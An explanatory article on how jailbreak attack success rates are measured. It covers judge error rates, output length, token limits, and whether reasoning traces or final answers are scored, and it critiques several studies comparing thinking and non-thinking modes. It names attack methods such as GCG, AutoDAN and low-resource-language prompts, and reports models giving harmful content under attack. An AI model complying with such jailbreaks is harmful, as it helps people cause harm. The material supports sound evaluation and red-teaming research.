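# Comparing jailbreak success rates across answer lengths and inference modes

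## What a jailbreak success rate measures

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon or running a fraud. A jailbreak is a rewording of such a request, or a change in how someone runs the model, that gets the model to comply anyway. Researchers usually report how well a jailbreak works, or how well a model resists one, as an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful. The judge, which decides whether an output is harmful, can be a person but is nearly always software, because a single study may produce millions of outputs.

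People mostly use these rates to make comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model handled harmful single-message requests badly a little more often than its recent predecessors did. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) compares Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning in otherwise identical multi-turn evaluations, and reports that its ASR was 44.83 percentage points lower with reasoning on. Reasoning may well have made Grok safer, but it also changes the text a model writes, often including its length and form, and a judge can score that text differently even where the harm in it is the same.

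### From request to verdict

Suppose a developer forbids its model to explain how to fold a paper boat, which stands in here for something dangerous. A tester asks for instructions and the model refuses. The tester then applies an attack, which rewords the request but keeps its goal, and picks an inference mode, which is how the model runs. The mode covers whether thinking is on, the decoding settings (how random each word choice is), how many outputs the tester samples, and the token limit (the maximum number of words or pieces of words the model may generate). Say the tester leaves thinking on, samples one output and sets a limit of 500 tokens.

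In its thinking trace, the reasoning text it writes before its final answer, the model describes all eight folds for making a paper boat. The final answer, the text meant for the user, opens with "I cannot help with paper boats" but then describes the first three folds. It is unclear whether this counts as a successful attack.

Whether a response counts as a successful jailbreak depends on the judge. Suppose folding a paper boat stands in for a harmful task, and a model's response contains a stock refusal phrase but also gives three of the eight folds. A keyword judge would detect the refusal phrase and record a failed jailbreak. A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labelled outputs, and the response could fall on either side of its threshold. A prompted language model is a general chat model with written scoring instructions, so its verdict would depend on whether those instructions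 cover refusal, detail, or both. A human judge might consider only whether someone could fold the boat from the response. When researchers check an automated judge, they usually use careful human ratings as the reference labels, meaning the verdicts they treat as correct.

The tester then repeats this with ninety-nine other forbidden requests. If the judge records thirty successes, the ASR is 30%. The denominator is the number of requests, so it stays at one hundred however many outputs the tester samples for each. Papers use "ASR" for both the one-shot rate, which samples one output per request, and the best-of-K rate, which counts a request as a success if the judge marks at least one of K outputs as a success.

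Real judges disagree at least as much as the hypothetical ones. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests for each, and scored the results in three ways. Attacks in low-resource languages had a mean ASR of 96.0% under keyword matching, 62.7% under a trained classifier and 2.7% under a prompted language model. On one of the models, Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English. A keyword judge counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal phrase. The prompted model was not always the strictest judge. For another attack, DeepInception, it gave an ASR of 37.3%, while the classifier gave zero.

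Some of that spread may come from how each procedure picked among several responses to the same request. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by reporting two judges' scores for the same 12 million completions from a small Qwen model. The success rate per completion was 0.044 under one judge and 0.003 under the other, a roughly fifteenfold gap.

### The quantity an ASR estimates

We can't say which of those numbers is right until someone says what the number is supposed to measure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) starts from this point. It is a position paper from Microsoft Research, published in the proceedings of NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference.

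Their analogy is a drug trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years and 40% of patients on the old one do, those figures describe the patients in the trial. "The new treatment is better" is a claim about other patients, and it depends on an estimand, which is the quantity a study is trying to estimate, as distinct from the number it reports. Similarly, if two jailbreaks have attack success rates of 0.65 and 0.40, the claim that the first is more effective is about requests and outputs nobody has tested.

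Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand for jailbreaks through a probabilistic threat model with three parts: a success criterion, which determines whether an output is truly undesirable for a given request; a distribution of harmful requests, from which the test requests are supposed to be sampled; and conditions, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints. Together with a rule for combining attempts, such as one-shot or best-of-K, these parts define the estimand as the probability that a request from the distribution, attacked under those conditions, succeeds by that criterion.

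Researchers rarely have direct access to the criterion, so they use a judge to approximate it, just as they use a list of test requests to approximate the distribution. In the paper-boat case, the criterion might be that a reader could fold the boat from the final answer alone, or it might also count the thinking trace, which contains all eight folds. These criteria define different estimands, and researchers would have to choose between them even with a perfect judge.

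Test conditions can change the ASR a lot. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the attack, the model and the decoding settings the same and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The new prompts gave the model a personality and were unrelated to safety. For one attack on Llama 2 7B, the ASR rose from 2% to 58%. A comparison of thinking on with thinking off therefore has to use the same system prompt for both, or it will also measure the effect of the prompt.

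With estimands in hand, Chouldechova and colleagues can say when two ASRs are comparable. They give a sufficient condition in two parts.

The paper's first requirement is conceptual coherence, which means that it must make sense to compare the estimands. Jailbreak papers violate this when they compare a best-of-K rate for one attack with a one-shot rate for another, which is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The problem is subtler when a paper claims that a model is more vulnerable on one topic than on another. If the requests about adult content happen to be easy and the requests about hate speech hard, the two rates differ for a reason that has little to do with the model. A criterion can also be precise but worthless, as in the paper's example of defining an undesirable output as one containing the word "hibiscus".

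The other part is measurement validity, which requires each ASR to be a valid measurement of its estimand. The choice of requests can undermine this before a judge scores any responses. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a large comparison of jailbreaks that used 160 "harmful" requests. With no attack, these requests had success rates between 31% and 52%, depending on the model. One of them asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, they found one that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model complied, seven that were borderline and two that would violate nothing. A high ASR on such a list partly reflects a model's willingness to answer ordinary questions.

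Chouldechova and colleagues also call comparable estimands a necessary condition for a meaningful comparison, so careful judging cannot make a comparison of two different quantities meaningful. Such a comparison may still reach the right conclusion, but only by luck. Their position has softened since an earlier workshop version, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (2024), which held that ASRs generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems.

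Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same procedure on both sides is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. For example, a benchmark is no longer a valid measure of a new model if its developers trained on the questions, even though the procedure hasn't changed. Conversely, a fair comparison of toxic speech in English and French needs one definition of toxicity but a different procedure for each language. Likewise, it is sensible to have one judge, with one prompt, score the outputs of both inference modes, but the judge may not be equally accurate on both.

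### How judge error enters the rate

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy against reference labels. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly harmful outputs that the judge calls harmful. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it calls harmful. Write *a* for the true success rate, and take the simplest case of one output per request. The judge can record a success in two ways: the output is harmful and the judge catches it, which happens with probability TPR × *a*, or the output is harmless and the judge flags it anyway, which happens with probability FPR × (1 − *a*). So

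expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

The reported rate equals *a* when the judge is perfect, or when its misses and false alarms happen to cancel. Otherwise it is biased, and a larger sample narrows the uncertainty around the reported rate without removing the bias.

Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make them look different. In their example, both systems have *a* = 0.5 and the judge is right on 80% of the outputs of each, yet the expected ASR is 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B. These figures determine the judge's error rates. When half the outputs are harmful, accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, so an accuracy of 0.8 means that TPR − FPR = 0.6. The expected ASR is the average of TPR and FPR, so TPR + FPR is 0.92 for A and 1.20 for B. Solving these equations gives the rates below, shown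 for 1,000 outputs from each system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful outputs | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful outputs the judge flags | 380 (TPR 0.76) | 450 (TPR 0.90) |
| Harmless outputs the judge flags | 80 (FPR 0.16) | 150 (FPR 0.30) |
| Judge's mistakes | 120 misses + 80 false alarms = 200 | 50 misses + 150 false alarms = 200 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge makes 200 mistakes on each system, but most of those on A are misses, which lower the measured rate, while most on B are false alarms, which raise it. Reporting only "80% agreement with human raters" for both would hide this difference. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the distortion can also reverse a ranking. If system B's true rate were 0.40, its expected ASR would be 0.54, still eight points higher than A's even though B would be the safer system.

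Some real judges are much worse than this. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three human annotators on the same 596 outputs. The TPR was 0.97 for a classifier trained for the task and 0.65, 0.17 and 0.06 for three prompted language models. The annotators found about 45% of the outputs harmful. Calculating from Gao's figures, the classifier would have reported a success rate of about 53%, and the prompted models about 36%, 8% and 3%. Those three were small open models with a prompt that Gao had not tuned, so the lowest figures are weak evidence of how a strong judge would perform today.

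A more recent model, gpt-5-mini, does better. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) reports that it over-flagged 5% and missed 23% against human labels. If those figures are read as an FPR of 0.05 and a TPR of 0.77, the formula gives an expected ASR of 41% when the true rate is 50%, and nearly 6% when the true rate is 1%. At a true rate of 1%, almost nine in ten recorded successes would be false alarms, so the ASR of a model that rarely fails mostly reflects the judge's false-positive rate.

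If a judge's error rates are the same on both sides of a comparison, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, so an imperfect judge shrinks it but keeps its direction as long as the judge is better than chance. But there is evidence that error rates vary. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, which rarely happened with other models. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked more vulnerable than Claude Haiku under the rule-based judge (40% against 24%) but less vulnerable under a ChatGPT judge (36% against 64%). *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) directly examines such shifts in attack and target model.

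For judging purposes, two inference modes of one model are much like two systems. The judge has its own TPR and FPR on responses produced with thinking on, and another pair on those produced with thinking off, so the formula applies to each mode separately. A study that has measured these rates in both modes can try to estimate the true success rates from the judged ones. If it has measured them in neither, a gap like the one between 0.46 and 0.60 could appear even if the two modes are equally safe.

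### Three ways length can move the score

The most visible difference between modes is often length, and length can reach the score by three separate routes.

A longer answer may contain more harm. If the short answer gives three folds of the paper boat and the long one gives all eight, a judge is right to score the long one higher. But length is a poor guide to harm. *HauntAttack* (2025) compared the average length and average risk score of responses from the DeepSeek-R1 series of reasoning models. Under several of its attack templates, the stronger models often wrote longer responses and also got higher risk scores. Under three older attacks, the stronger models generally got lower risk scores and in some cases wrote less. The study attributes this difference to whether the model recognizes the malicious intent. A capable model that misses the intent engages more deeply with the request,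 while one that recognizes it stops or changes course.

The judge may also show length bias, meaning that length changes the score when the harm is the same. For example, a streaming detector checks a response as the model produces it and raises an alarm once its score crosses a threshold, so a longer response gives it more chances to raise one. *TRACE* (2026), which tests such detectors, notes that longer responses can therefore raise both the share of harmful responses caught and the share of safe responses wrongly flagged. It also found that false positives can be concentrated on long responses even when the overall FPR doesn't show it. An FPR measured on short answers would then be the wrong one to use in the formula for a mode that writes long ones.

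Judges can also err in the other direction. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that adding tokens to the end of a harmful output can hardly make it harmless, unless the added tokens retract what came before. If an ASR falls as outputs get longer, there is therefore reason to suspect judge error.

A correlation between length and score can't show whether longer responses are more harmful or the judge is scoring them wrongly. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) examined 998 responses, between 6 and 95 words long, that a classifier had marked as refusals. Almost all of them (96.3%) got the safest possible score, yet length and judged harmfulness still correlated at r = 0.208. Some of the longer refusals may have included a little harmful detail, or the judge may have reacted to the extra words. Finding out would require reading the responses, and the averages don't help much. Refusals from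 a model trained on one fixed refusal averaged about 17 words and a score of 1.09, while those from a model trained on the original labels averaged about 26 words and a slightly lower score of 1.05.

Finally, a length limit may cut off the text. A limit on the model's output can stop an answer partway through, and a limit on the judge's input can leave the judge with only the beginning. Gao's prompted judges, for instance, received only the first 512 tokens of each output. If the paper-boat answer had opened with 600 tokens on the history of origami, a judge with that limit would have found nothing objectionable, even though the user received all the folding instructions. When thinking is on, the trace can use up most or all of the model's output limit before the final answer gets underway.

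The three routes affect different terms in the formula. Extra harm raises *a*. Length bias changes the TPR or the FPR but not *a*. A limit on the judge's reading mostly lowers the TPR, because the judge doesn't see harm that comes late in the answer. A limit on the model changes the output, so *a* becomes the true rate for truncated answers, which is a different estimand from the rate for complete ones. If the product enforces the same limit on its users, the truncated rate may be the right one to measure, and the limit belongs in the threat model. Only the extra harm is a difference in safety. A single comparison of thinking on with thinking off can involve all three routes, and their effects on the measured rate may be in different directions.

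### When the rates need not be comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply their argument to all red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. Much of it aims only at an "existence proof", meaning that it tries to show a certain failure is possible or to find failures nobody had thought of. One harmful output is enough for that. The output must really be harmful, but a person can check that by reading it, and the finding doesn't require a distribution of requests or a second rate for comparison.

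Testers can also report effort instead of a success rate. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that jailbreaking a given model took the team about five hours for a narrow set of biological-misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Anyone who ranks models by time spent still has to ask what the number estimates and how well.

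## HarmBench and the output token limit

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, counted at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier work on automated jailbreaks. They built a benchmark to replace them, with 510 harmful requests, 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences. They found that the number of tokens the target model generates could change the ASR by up to 30% when the judge was a keyword list. Earlier papers had not standardized this number, so they called comparisons between those papers "effectively meaningless". The benchmark's models, such as Llama 2, Vicuna and GPT-4, are now old, and their scores are weak evidence of current safety, but the measurement problem remains and thinking models have made it worse.

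The token limit is part of how HarmBench defines the ASR of an attack on a model *f*:

ASR = (1/*N*) Σ *c*(*f*<sub>T</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>), *y*).

Here *y* is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>N</sub> are the attack prompts, *f*<sub>T</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is the model's reply when it generates T tokens, and *c* is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Two papers that use the same attack, model and judge can still get different results if their values of T differ.

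### Why a keyword score falls as outputs get longer

Mazeika and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so the output at a limit of 50 tokens is the first 50 tokens of the output at a limit of 512. A keyword judge that searches the whole output for listed refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", will therefore find any phrase in the longer output that it found in the shorter one. With such a judge, raising the limit can only lower the ASR or leave it unchanged.

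A longer limit can lower the measured success rate by correcting an error or by introducing one. A short limit may cut the model off before it refuses, so the judge records a false success that a longer limit corrects. But a long, fully compliant answer has more chances to contain a listed refusal phrase by accident, which makes the judge miss a real success.

A judge that looks for harmful content tends instead to give lower success rates for shorter outputs, since they may stop before the harmful part. Suppose a model forbidden to explain how to fold paper boats gives three replies, each opening with 50 tokens on the history of origami. The model then refuses in the first reply, gives all eight folds in the second, and gives all eight folds in the third but adds "I cannot promise it will float".

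| Reply after the introduction | Keyword judge, 50 tokens | Keyword judge, 512 tokens | Content judge, 50 tokens | Content judge, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | success | failure | failure | failure |
| Eight folds | success | success | failure | success |
| Eight folds, then "I cannot promise it will float" | success | failure | failure | success |
| ASR | 100% | 33% | 0% | 67% |

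Two of the three complete replies explain how to fold the boat, so the true success rate for complete replies is 67%. The keyword judge's estimate is too high at one token limit and too low at the other.

### The 512-token standard and its classifier

In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues fixed the output limit at 512 tokens so that their metric would converge. They also replaced the keyword list with a trained classifier, which they describe as more robust to the token count.

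The classifier is a version of Llama 2 13B trained on GPT-4's labels. In each round, GPT-4 labelled a new set of roughly 10,000 to 15,000 completions. The researchers added to the training data any completions that GPT-4 and the current classifier labelled differently, then retrained from the original Llama 2 model. They repeated this process 15 times. On a validation set of about 600 completions, the final classifier matched human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 88.4% for a GPT-4 judge from an earlier paper and 69.9% for the keyword list.

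HarmBench counts a clear attempt at the harmful behaviour as a success, even if the model's code has bugs. This probably helps the score stabilise as outputs get longer, because text after a clear attempt seldom changes the verdict. But the criteria also exclude vague or very short instances, so an answer that the token limit cuts off early may count as a failure when the complete answer would have been a success.

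Mazeika and colleagues also argued that a judge should pass tests on unusual outputs before anyone relies on it. Their tests used three kinds of output: completions that start with a refusal but then carry out the request, harmless text from an ordinary instruction-tuning dataset, and harmful completions that answer a different request. Only the refuse-then-comply completions are successful jailbreaks, so a judge's accuracy on them is its TPR, and its accuracy on each of the other two sets is one minus its FPR on that set.

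| Judge | Refuses, then complies | Harmless text | Harmful, but for another request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 45.2% | 28.2% | 35.2% |
| GPTFuzz (trained classifier) | 68.9% | 96.3% | 35.2% |
| Llama Guard (trained classifier) | 50.8% | 99.0% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 with an earlier paper's prompt | 89.0% | 100.0% | 78.7% |
| HarmBench classifier | 95.7% | 98.0% | 93.4% |

The keyword list does worst on harmless text, most of which it counts as a successful jailbreak. Llama Guard almost never mislabels harmless text this way, but it misses about half of the completions in which the model refuses and then complies.

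None of these tests varies output length or cuts an output off partway, so a judge could pass all of them and still handle unfinished answers badly. Even a judge that scores well on refuse-then-comply completions can't detect the compliance if the model reaches its token limit just after the refusal.

### Judging the response to its end

HarmBench's limit did not become universal. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) report in *Position*, a critique of how researchers evaluate model safety, that the field still has no consistent standard. They recommend judging the full response, up to the model's end-of-turn marker. They argue that people mostly use chatbots without a tight limit on the reply, so an attacker would get the complete reply.

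They also note that some evaluations fix the number of tokens the model generates, while others fix the number the judge reads. A limit on the judge alone is easier to correct, because the researcher still has the full text and can rerun the judge. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), a study of choosing between models for each query, similarly notes that shortening its saved outputs shows what a lower limit would have lost, but not what a higher one would have recovered.

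Beyer and colleagues acknowledge arguments for both kinds of fixed length. Limiting generation reduces computing time, which matters for attacks that query a model many times. Complete responses also vary more in length, so any length bias in a prompted judge can affect the results more.

Some responses have no natural end. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which the thinking variants of two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, kept reasoning indefinitely without closing their thinking trace on a non-trivial fraction of prompts. Even an evaluator who wants complete responses needs some limit, and a rule for scoring the outputs that reach it.

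Even so, scoring the full response seems the better default for a claim about what an attacker can get from an ordinary chatbot. The 512-token rule made HarmBench's scores more comparable with each other, but it also relied on an assumption about how early in a response a model gives the requested content.

### When the trace uses up the limit

That assumption fails for thinking models, whose trace and final answer usually share one token limit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models with reinforcement learning, describes an evaluator copying a limit from a setup for models that don't reason. The trace reaches the limit before the model writes an answer, and the evaluation gives the model zero. The guide recommends checking how often outputs hit the limit before trusting the score.

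Mathematics benchmarks give an idea of the size of the effect, because an unfinished answer there is usually wrong. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested a 512-token limit, the same as HarmBench's, on 1,319 grade-school problems. Accuracy was 99.0% for outputs that finished and 31.8% for those that did not. Some of that gap may be because harder problems need longer traces. *The Coupling Tax* also found that with a 128-token limit, nearly all unfinished outputs had no answer.

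Raising the limit on the same questions better isolates its effect. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising it from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved the result on 197 of 512 items and worsened it on none. In another, limits of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens gave the same result on 99.47% of 1,319 answers. The book therefore recommends setting the limit from measured output lengths and measuring outputs with reasoning separately.

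Output limits have also affected safety-related evaluations. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, audited how often outputs hit the limit in their tests, including one of whether a model gives in when a user insists on a false claim. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a thinking model, hit the limit in 95.7% of the trials in that test, but in only 8.1% after they raised its limit to 24,287 tokens. The first results were weak evidence of whether the model gives in to pressure, because it had rarely finished a reply.

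Some recent studies adjust the limit by model. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) measured how a method for speeding up certain models affects their refusals. It kept HarmBench's 512-token limit for most models but allowed GPT-OSS 1,536 tokens, because that model reasons before it answers. Unequal limits can be fairer than equal ones if they give each model room to reach its answer. Whether 1,536 tokens is enough depends on the length of the reasoning traces, which may be longer for harmful requests wrapped in a jailbreak than for plain harmful requests.

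The output limit needed to avoid cutting off responses varies a lot with the task. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, only 31 of 45,000 responses hit the limit of 65,536 tokens, and 25 of those had ended in an exact repeating loop, which a higher limit would probably not have fixed. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, every model hit the limit in under 1% of outputs on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. On harder problems from the AIME competition, reasoning models hit it in 6.8% to 11.4% of outputs, and the other models in 0.3% to 6.8%. So a generous limit that is the same for all models can still cut off one side of a comparison more often than the other.

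### Scoring an output that never reached its answer

Suppose a thinking model would give a harmful final answer to 40 of 100 requests if it always finished, and that the judge makes no mistakes on finished answers. The limit stops 30 of the outputs during the trace, and which ones it stops has nothing to do with harm. Of the 70 that finish, 40%, or 28, are harmful. If the evaluation counts the 30 unfinished outputs as safe, it reports an ASR of 28%. In general, if *a* is the true rate and *t* is the share of outputs that hit the limit before the answer,

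reported ASR = *a* × (1 − *t*).

If the same model with thinking off is just as willing to help but always finishes its answer, its ASR is 40%. The token limit alone would then make thinking appear to lower ASR by 12 percentage points.

A keyword judge that reads only the final answer makes the opposite mistake. An empty answer contains no refusal phrase, so the judge counts all 30 unfinished outputs as successes and the ASR becomes 58%. If 28 of 100 outputs are harmful and 30 are unfinished, the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 58%.

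Dropping the unfinished outputs gives 28 out of 70, which is the correct 40%, but only because hitting the limit was unrelated to harm. In practice, there is good reason to think the two are related. Wang and colleagues compared finished and unfinished outputs on harmful requests for 14 models. In 13 of them, the judge rated unfinished outputs safe 8 to 44 percentage points less often than finished ones. The exception was phi-4, which hardly ever hit the limit. Compliant answers tend to be longer than refusals, so reaching the limit may itself be a sign of compliance. The judge also counted partial help as unsafe, so an unfinished answer could still fail.

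If the same is true of outputs that stop during the trace, dropping them removes a disproportionate share of the harmful cases. If 18 of the 30 unfinished outputs (60%) would have ended in a harmful answer and the true rate is still 40%, only 22 of the 70 finished outputs (31%) are harmful.

| Treatment of the 30 unfinished outputs | ASR if cut-offs are unrelated to harm | ASR if 60% would have been harmful |
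|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 28% | 22% |
| Drop | 40% | 31% |
| Count as successes (keyword judge, empty answer) | 58% | 52% |
| Raise the limit until all finish | 40% | 40% |

Wang and colleagues flag a result when the share of unfinished outputs, multiplied by the gap in pass rates, is at least 0.04. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus on harmful requests, 11.6% of outputs hit the limit even after the increase and the gap was 0.25, so the product is about 0.03, below the threshold. This product is the distortion one would expect if the unfinished outputs would otherwise have passed as often as the finished ones. Wang and colleagues treat it as an upper bound, but the error could be larger if the unfinished outputs would have behaved differently. Raising the limit also doesn't always solve the problem. Qwen3-30B-A3B hit the limit on 22.9% of harmful-request trials, which Wang and colleagues trace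 to adversarial prompts that made the model repeat stacked accent marks in a loop.

Recent studies handle unfinished outputs in different ways. *TRACE*, a benchmark for safety detectors, removes samples that lack a trace or a final answer. This is reasonable for testing detectors, which need text to classify, but an ASR computed after the removal covers only the requests on which the model finished. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* forced models to stop thinking after 32,000 tokens and answer. This avoids empty answers, but the result then applies to a model with interrupted reasoning, which is a different inference mode from unrestricted thinking.

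An empty answer can also be a refusal. *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding performance, reports outputs that hit the limit separately from outputs with no code. Of nine empty results from Claude Fable 5, six were safety refusals. Many outputs from other models hit the limit after giving a complete solution. In a jailbreak evaluation, then, neither an empty answer nor a cut-off shows whether the attack worked. Most model-serving software records why generation stopped. Keeping that record next to the judge's verdict lets a reader see how many of the "safe" outputs were refusals and how many ran out of tokens.

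## Scoring the reasoning together with the answer

A thinking model writes a reasoning trace and a final answer for each request, and the evaluator has to decide whether the judge reads one or both. With thinking off, there is only the answer. A judge that reads everything has more text to find harm in when thinking is on, so the ASR can rise even if every output finishes and the answers are no more harmful.

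*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) compared nine models with and without thinking on AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, and on 400 requests from HarmBench. Testing four attacks on each model with each benchmark gave 72 comparisons. The ASR was higher with thinking in 64 of them, lower in four and the same in four. Yang concludes that thinking makes models easier to jailbreak. The table shows three of the increases and all four decreases.

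| Model | Attack | Benchmark | ASR, thinking off | ASR, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GCG | AdvBench | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GCG | AdvBench | 5.6% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | AutoDAN | AdvBench | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ICA | AdvBench | 75.6% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ICA | HarmBench | 62.5% | 55.5% |
| Qwen (hosted) | AutoDAN | AdvBench | 38.3% | 29.2% |
| Doubao (hosted) | Virtual Context | HarmBench | 14.3% | 7.1% |

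### Which comparisons isolate thinking

Users can switch thinking on or off in the Qwen3 models, so each model can serve as its own baseline. The two DeepSeek R1 Distill models always think, so Yang compared them with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DeepSeek built the distilled models from different ones, which *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. Yang notes that the Instruct models have had alignment training, which makes them safer. The difference in training could explain much of the gap in ASR under GCG between Llama-3-8B-Instruct (0.2%) and the distilled Llama model (39.0%).

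Jiang and colleagues provide a closer baseline by giving the distilled models an empty reasoning trace, so that the same weights answer without thinking. On StrongREJECT, a set of 310 harmful requests, this raised the share of safe outputs from the distilled Llama 8B model from 46.6% to 99.7%. The result supports Yang's conclusion for these models, although an empty trace is an unusual input for a model that DeepSeek trained to think every time.

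Yang's test of DeepSeek's hosted service also compared two models, one based on DeepSeek-V3 and the other on DeepSeek-R1. Excluding comparisons between different models leaves 48 of the 72, and the ASR was higher with thinking in 41 of those.

Four more comparisons are doubtful. For the open Qwen3 models, seven of the eight AutoDAN figures on HarmBench are the same as those on AdvBench, and the eighth differs by 0.1 points. One of the repeated figures, 82.9%, is possible with AdvBench's 520 requests but not with HarmBench's 400, where 331 successes would round to 82.8% and 332 would be 83.0%. The HarmBench row probably repeats the AdvBench results. Without it, thinking had the higher ASR in 37 of 44 comparisons.

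Sixteen of those 44 involve the hosted Qwen and Doubao models, which Yang attacked with prompts that had already succeeded against open models. If most of those successes came from thinking mode, the selection would favour attacks that work better in that mode. The remaining pattern is still lopsided, and better baselines might not remove it. The choice of which text to score is a more serious problem because it affects all 44.

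### What Yang's judge read

Yang's judge combined three language models, from the Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek families, and counted an output as harmful only if all three classified it as harmful. On 1,440 labelled outputs, the combined verdict matched the label 99.4% of the time, while the individual models matched it 77.4%, 93.6% and 91.1% of the time. These figures are rates of agreement, because the denominator is all 1,440 outputs. Yang calls them precision, which normally means the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful.

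Even as a measure of agreement, 99.4% may be too high. Yang's appendix lists 561 harmful outputs before "manual correction" and 570 after, which suggests that the annotator started from the vote and changed nine verdicts. Someone who labelled the outputs without seeing the vote would probably have disagreed with it more often.

Keyword matching did much worse. Its agreement with the unanimous vote, which Yang reports as precision, was 60.1%. The vote labelled 61.0% of the outputs safe, so a judge that labelled everything safe would have scored slightly better. Yang attributes the poor result to models discussing in their traces whether a request is legal or ethical, since the list treats words such as "illegal" as signs of refusal. The standard list, which *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reprints, also includes "never" and "is not", and a long trace will usually contain at least one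 of them. Jiang and colleagues found somewhat better agreement, 70.2%, between keyword matching and human labels on 272 outputs from reasoning models.

This also weakens Yang's inference that the models knew the requests were harmful and answered anyway. Yang cites the strings from the refusal list that appeared in about 80% of the harmful responses. Some of the models may have known, but a phrase like "is not" isn't evidence that they did.

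Yang's explanation also implies that the keyword matcher scanned the traces. The prompt for the three voting models suggests that they read the traces too. Its second worked example includes a full thinking trace in the "Answer" to be rated, and the verdict is "Harmful". The final answer in that example is also harmful, so it doesn't show how the judge should rate a harmful trace that ends in a refusal. But one of the prompt's criteria covers answers that respond hypothetically to a harmful request without clearly rejecting it, and a trace can easily fit that description partway through. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) describes traces that consider unsafe possibilities before turning to a safe response.

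Requiring a unanimous vote does not solve this. If a trace contains harmful instructions but the final answer is safe, all three models can correctly flag the trace, and a human annotator who reads the same text will agree with them.

### How much the trace can add

Jiang and colleagues used the classifier Llama Guard to rate DeepSeek-R1's traces and answers separately on StrongREJECT and on WildJailbreak, a dataset of jailbreak prompts. On StrongREJECT, 34.8% of outputs were unsafe in both parts, 22.4% only in the trace and 1.7% only in the answer. On WildJailbreak, the shares were 36.5%, 8.1% and 6.5%. The ASR therefore depends on whether an unsafe trace, an unsafe answer or either one counts as a success.

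| Text that counts | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Trace only | 57.2% | 44.6% |
| Answer only | 36.5% | 43.0% |
| Either | 58.9% | 51.1% |

If the same model with thinking off also gave harmful answers to 36.5% of the StrongREJECT requests, counting harm in either the reasoning or the answer would make thinking look 22.4 percentage points worse, even though the rate of harmful answers was the same. Only one of the 37 increases left in Yang's results is larger, the rise from 5.6% to 33.3% for Qwen3-1.7B.

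We can't conclude that trace scoring explains the other 36, because the 22.4 points come from DeepSeek-R1 models, whose traces contain much more harmful text than Qwen3's. In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that directly harmful content made up 37.5% of the distilled 8B model's trace tokens but only 4.7% of Qwen3-8B's. There is also some evidence that thinking makes Qwen3 give harmful answers more often. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers rose from 35.4% to 41.4% with thinking on.

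The decreases in Yang's results are in one respect more convincing than the increases. If the judge flags an output whenever the trace or the answer is harmful, including the trace can only raise the ASR. Qwen3-1.7B's fall from 75.6% to 55.2% under ICA would then understate how much safer its answers became. But warnings in the trace might instead make the judge more lenient about the answer.

### Long traces and harmful answers

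Yang also found that harmful responses tended to have longer traces, and presents excessive thinking length as a characteristic of successful attacks. This correlation could arise in several ways without long thinking causing harm. A model that goes on to comply may plan its answer in the trace, which takes more words than deciding to refuse. Some requests may be both harder to recognise as harmful and longer to work through. If the judge reads the trace, a longer one also contains more material it could flag.

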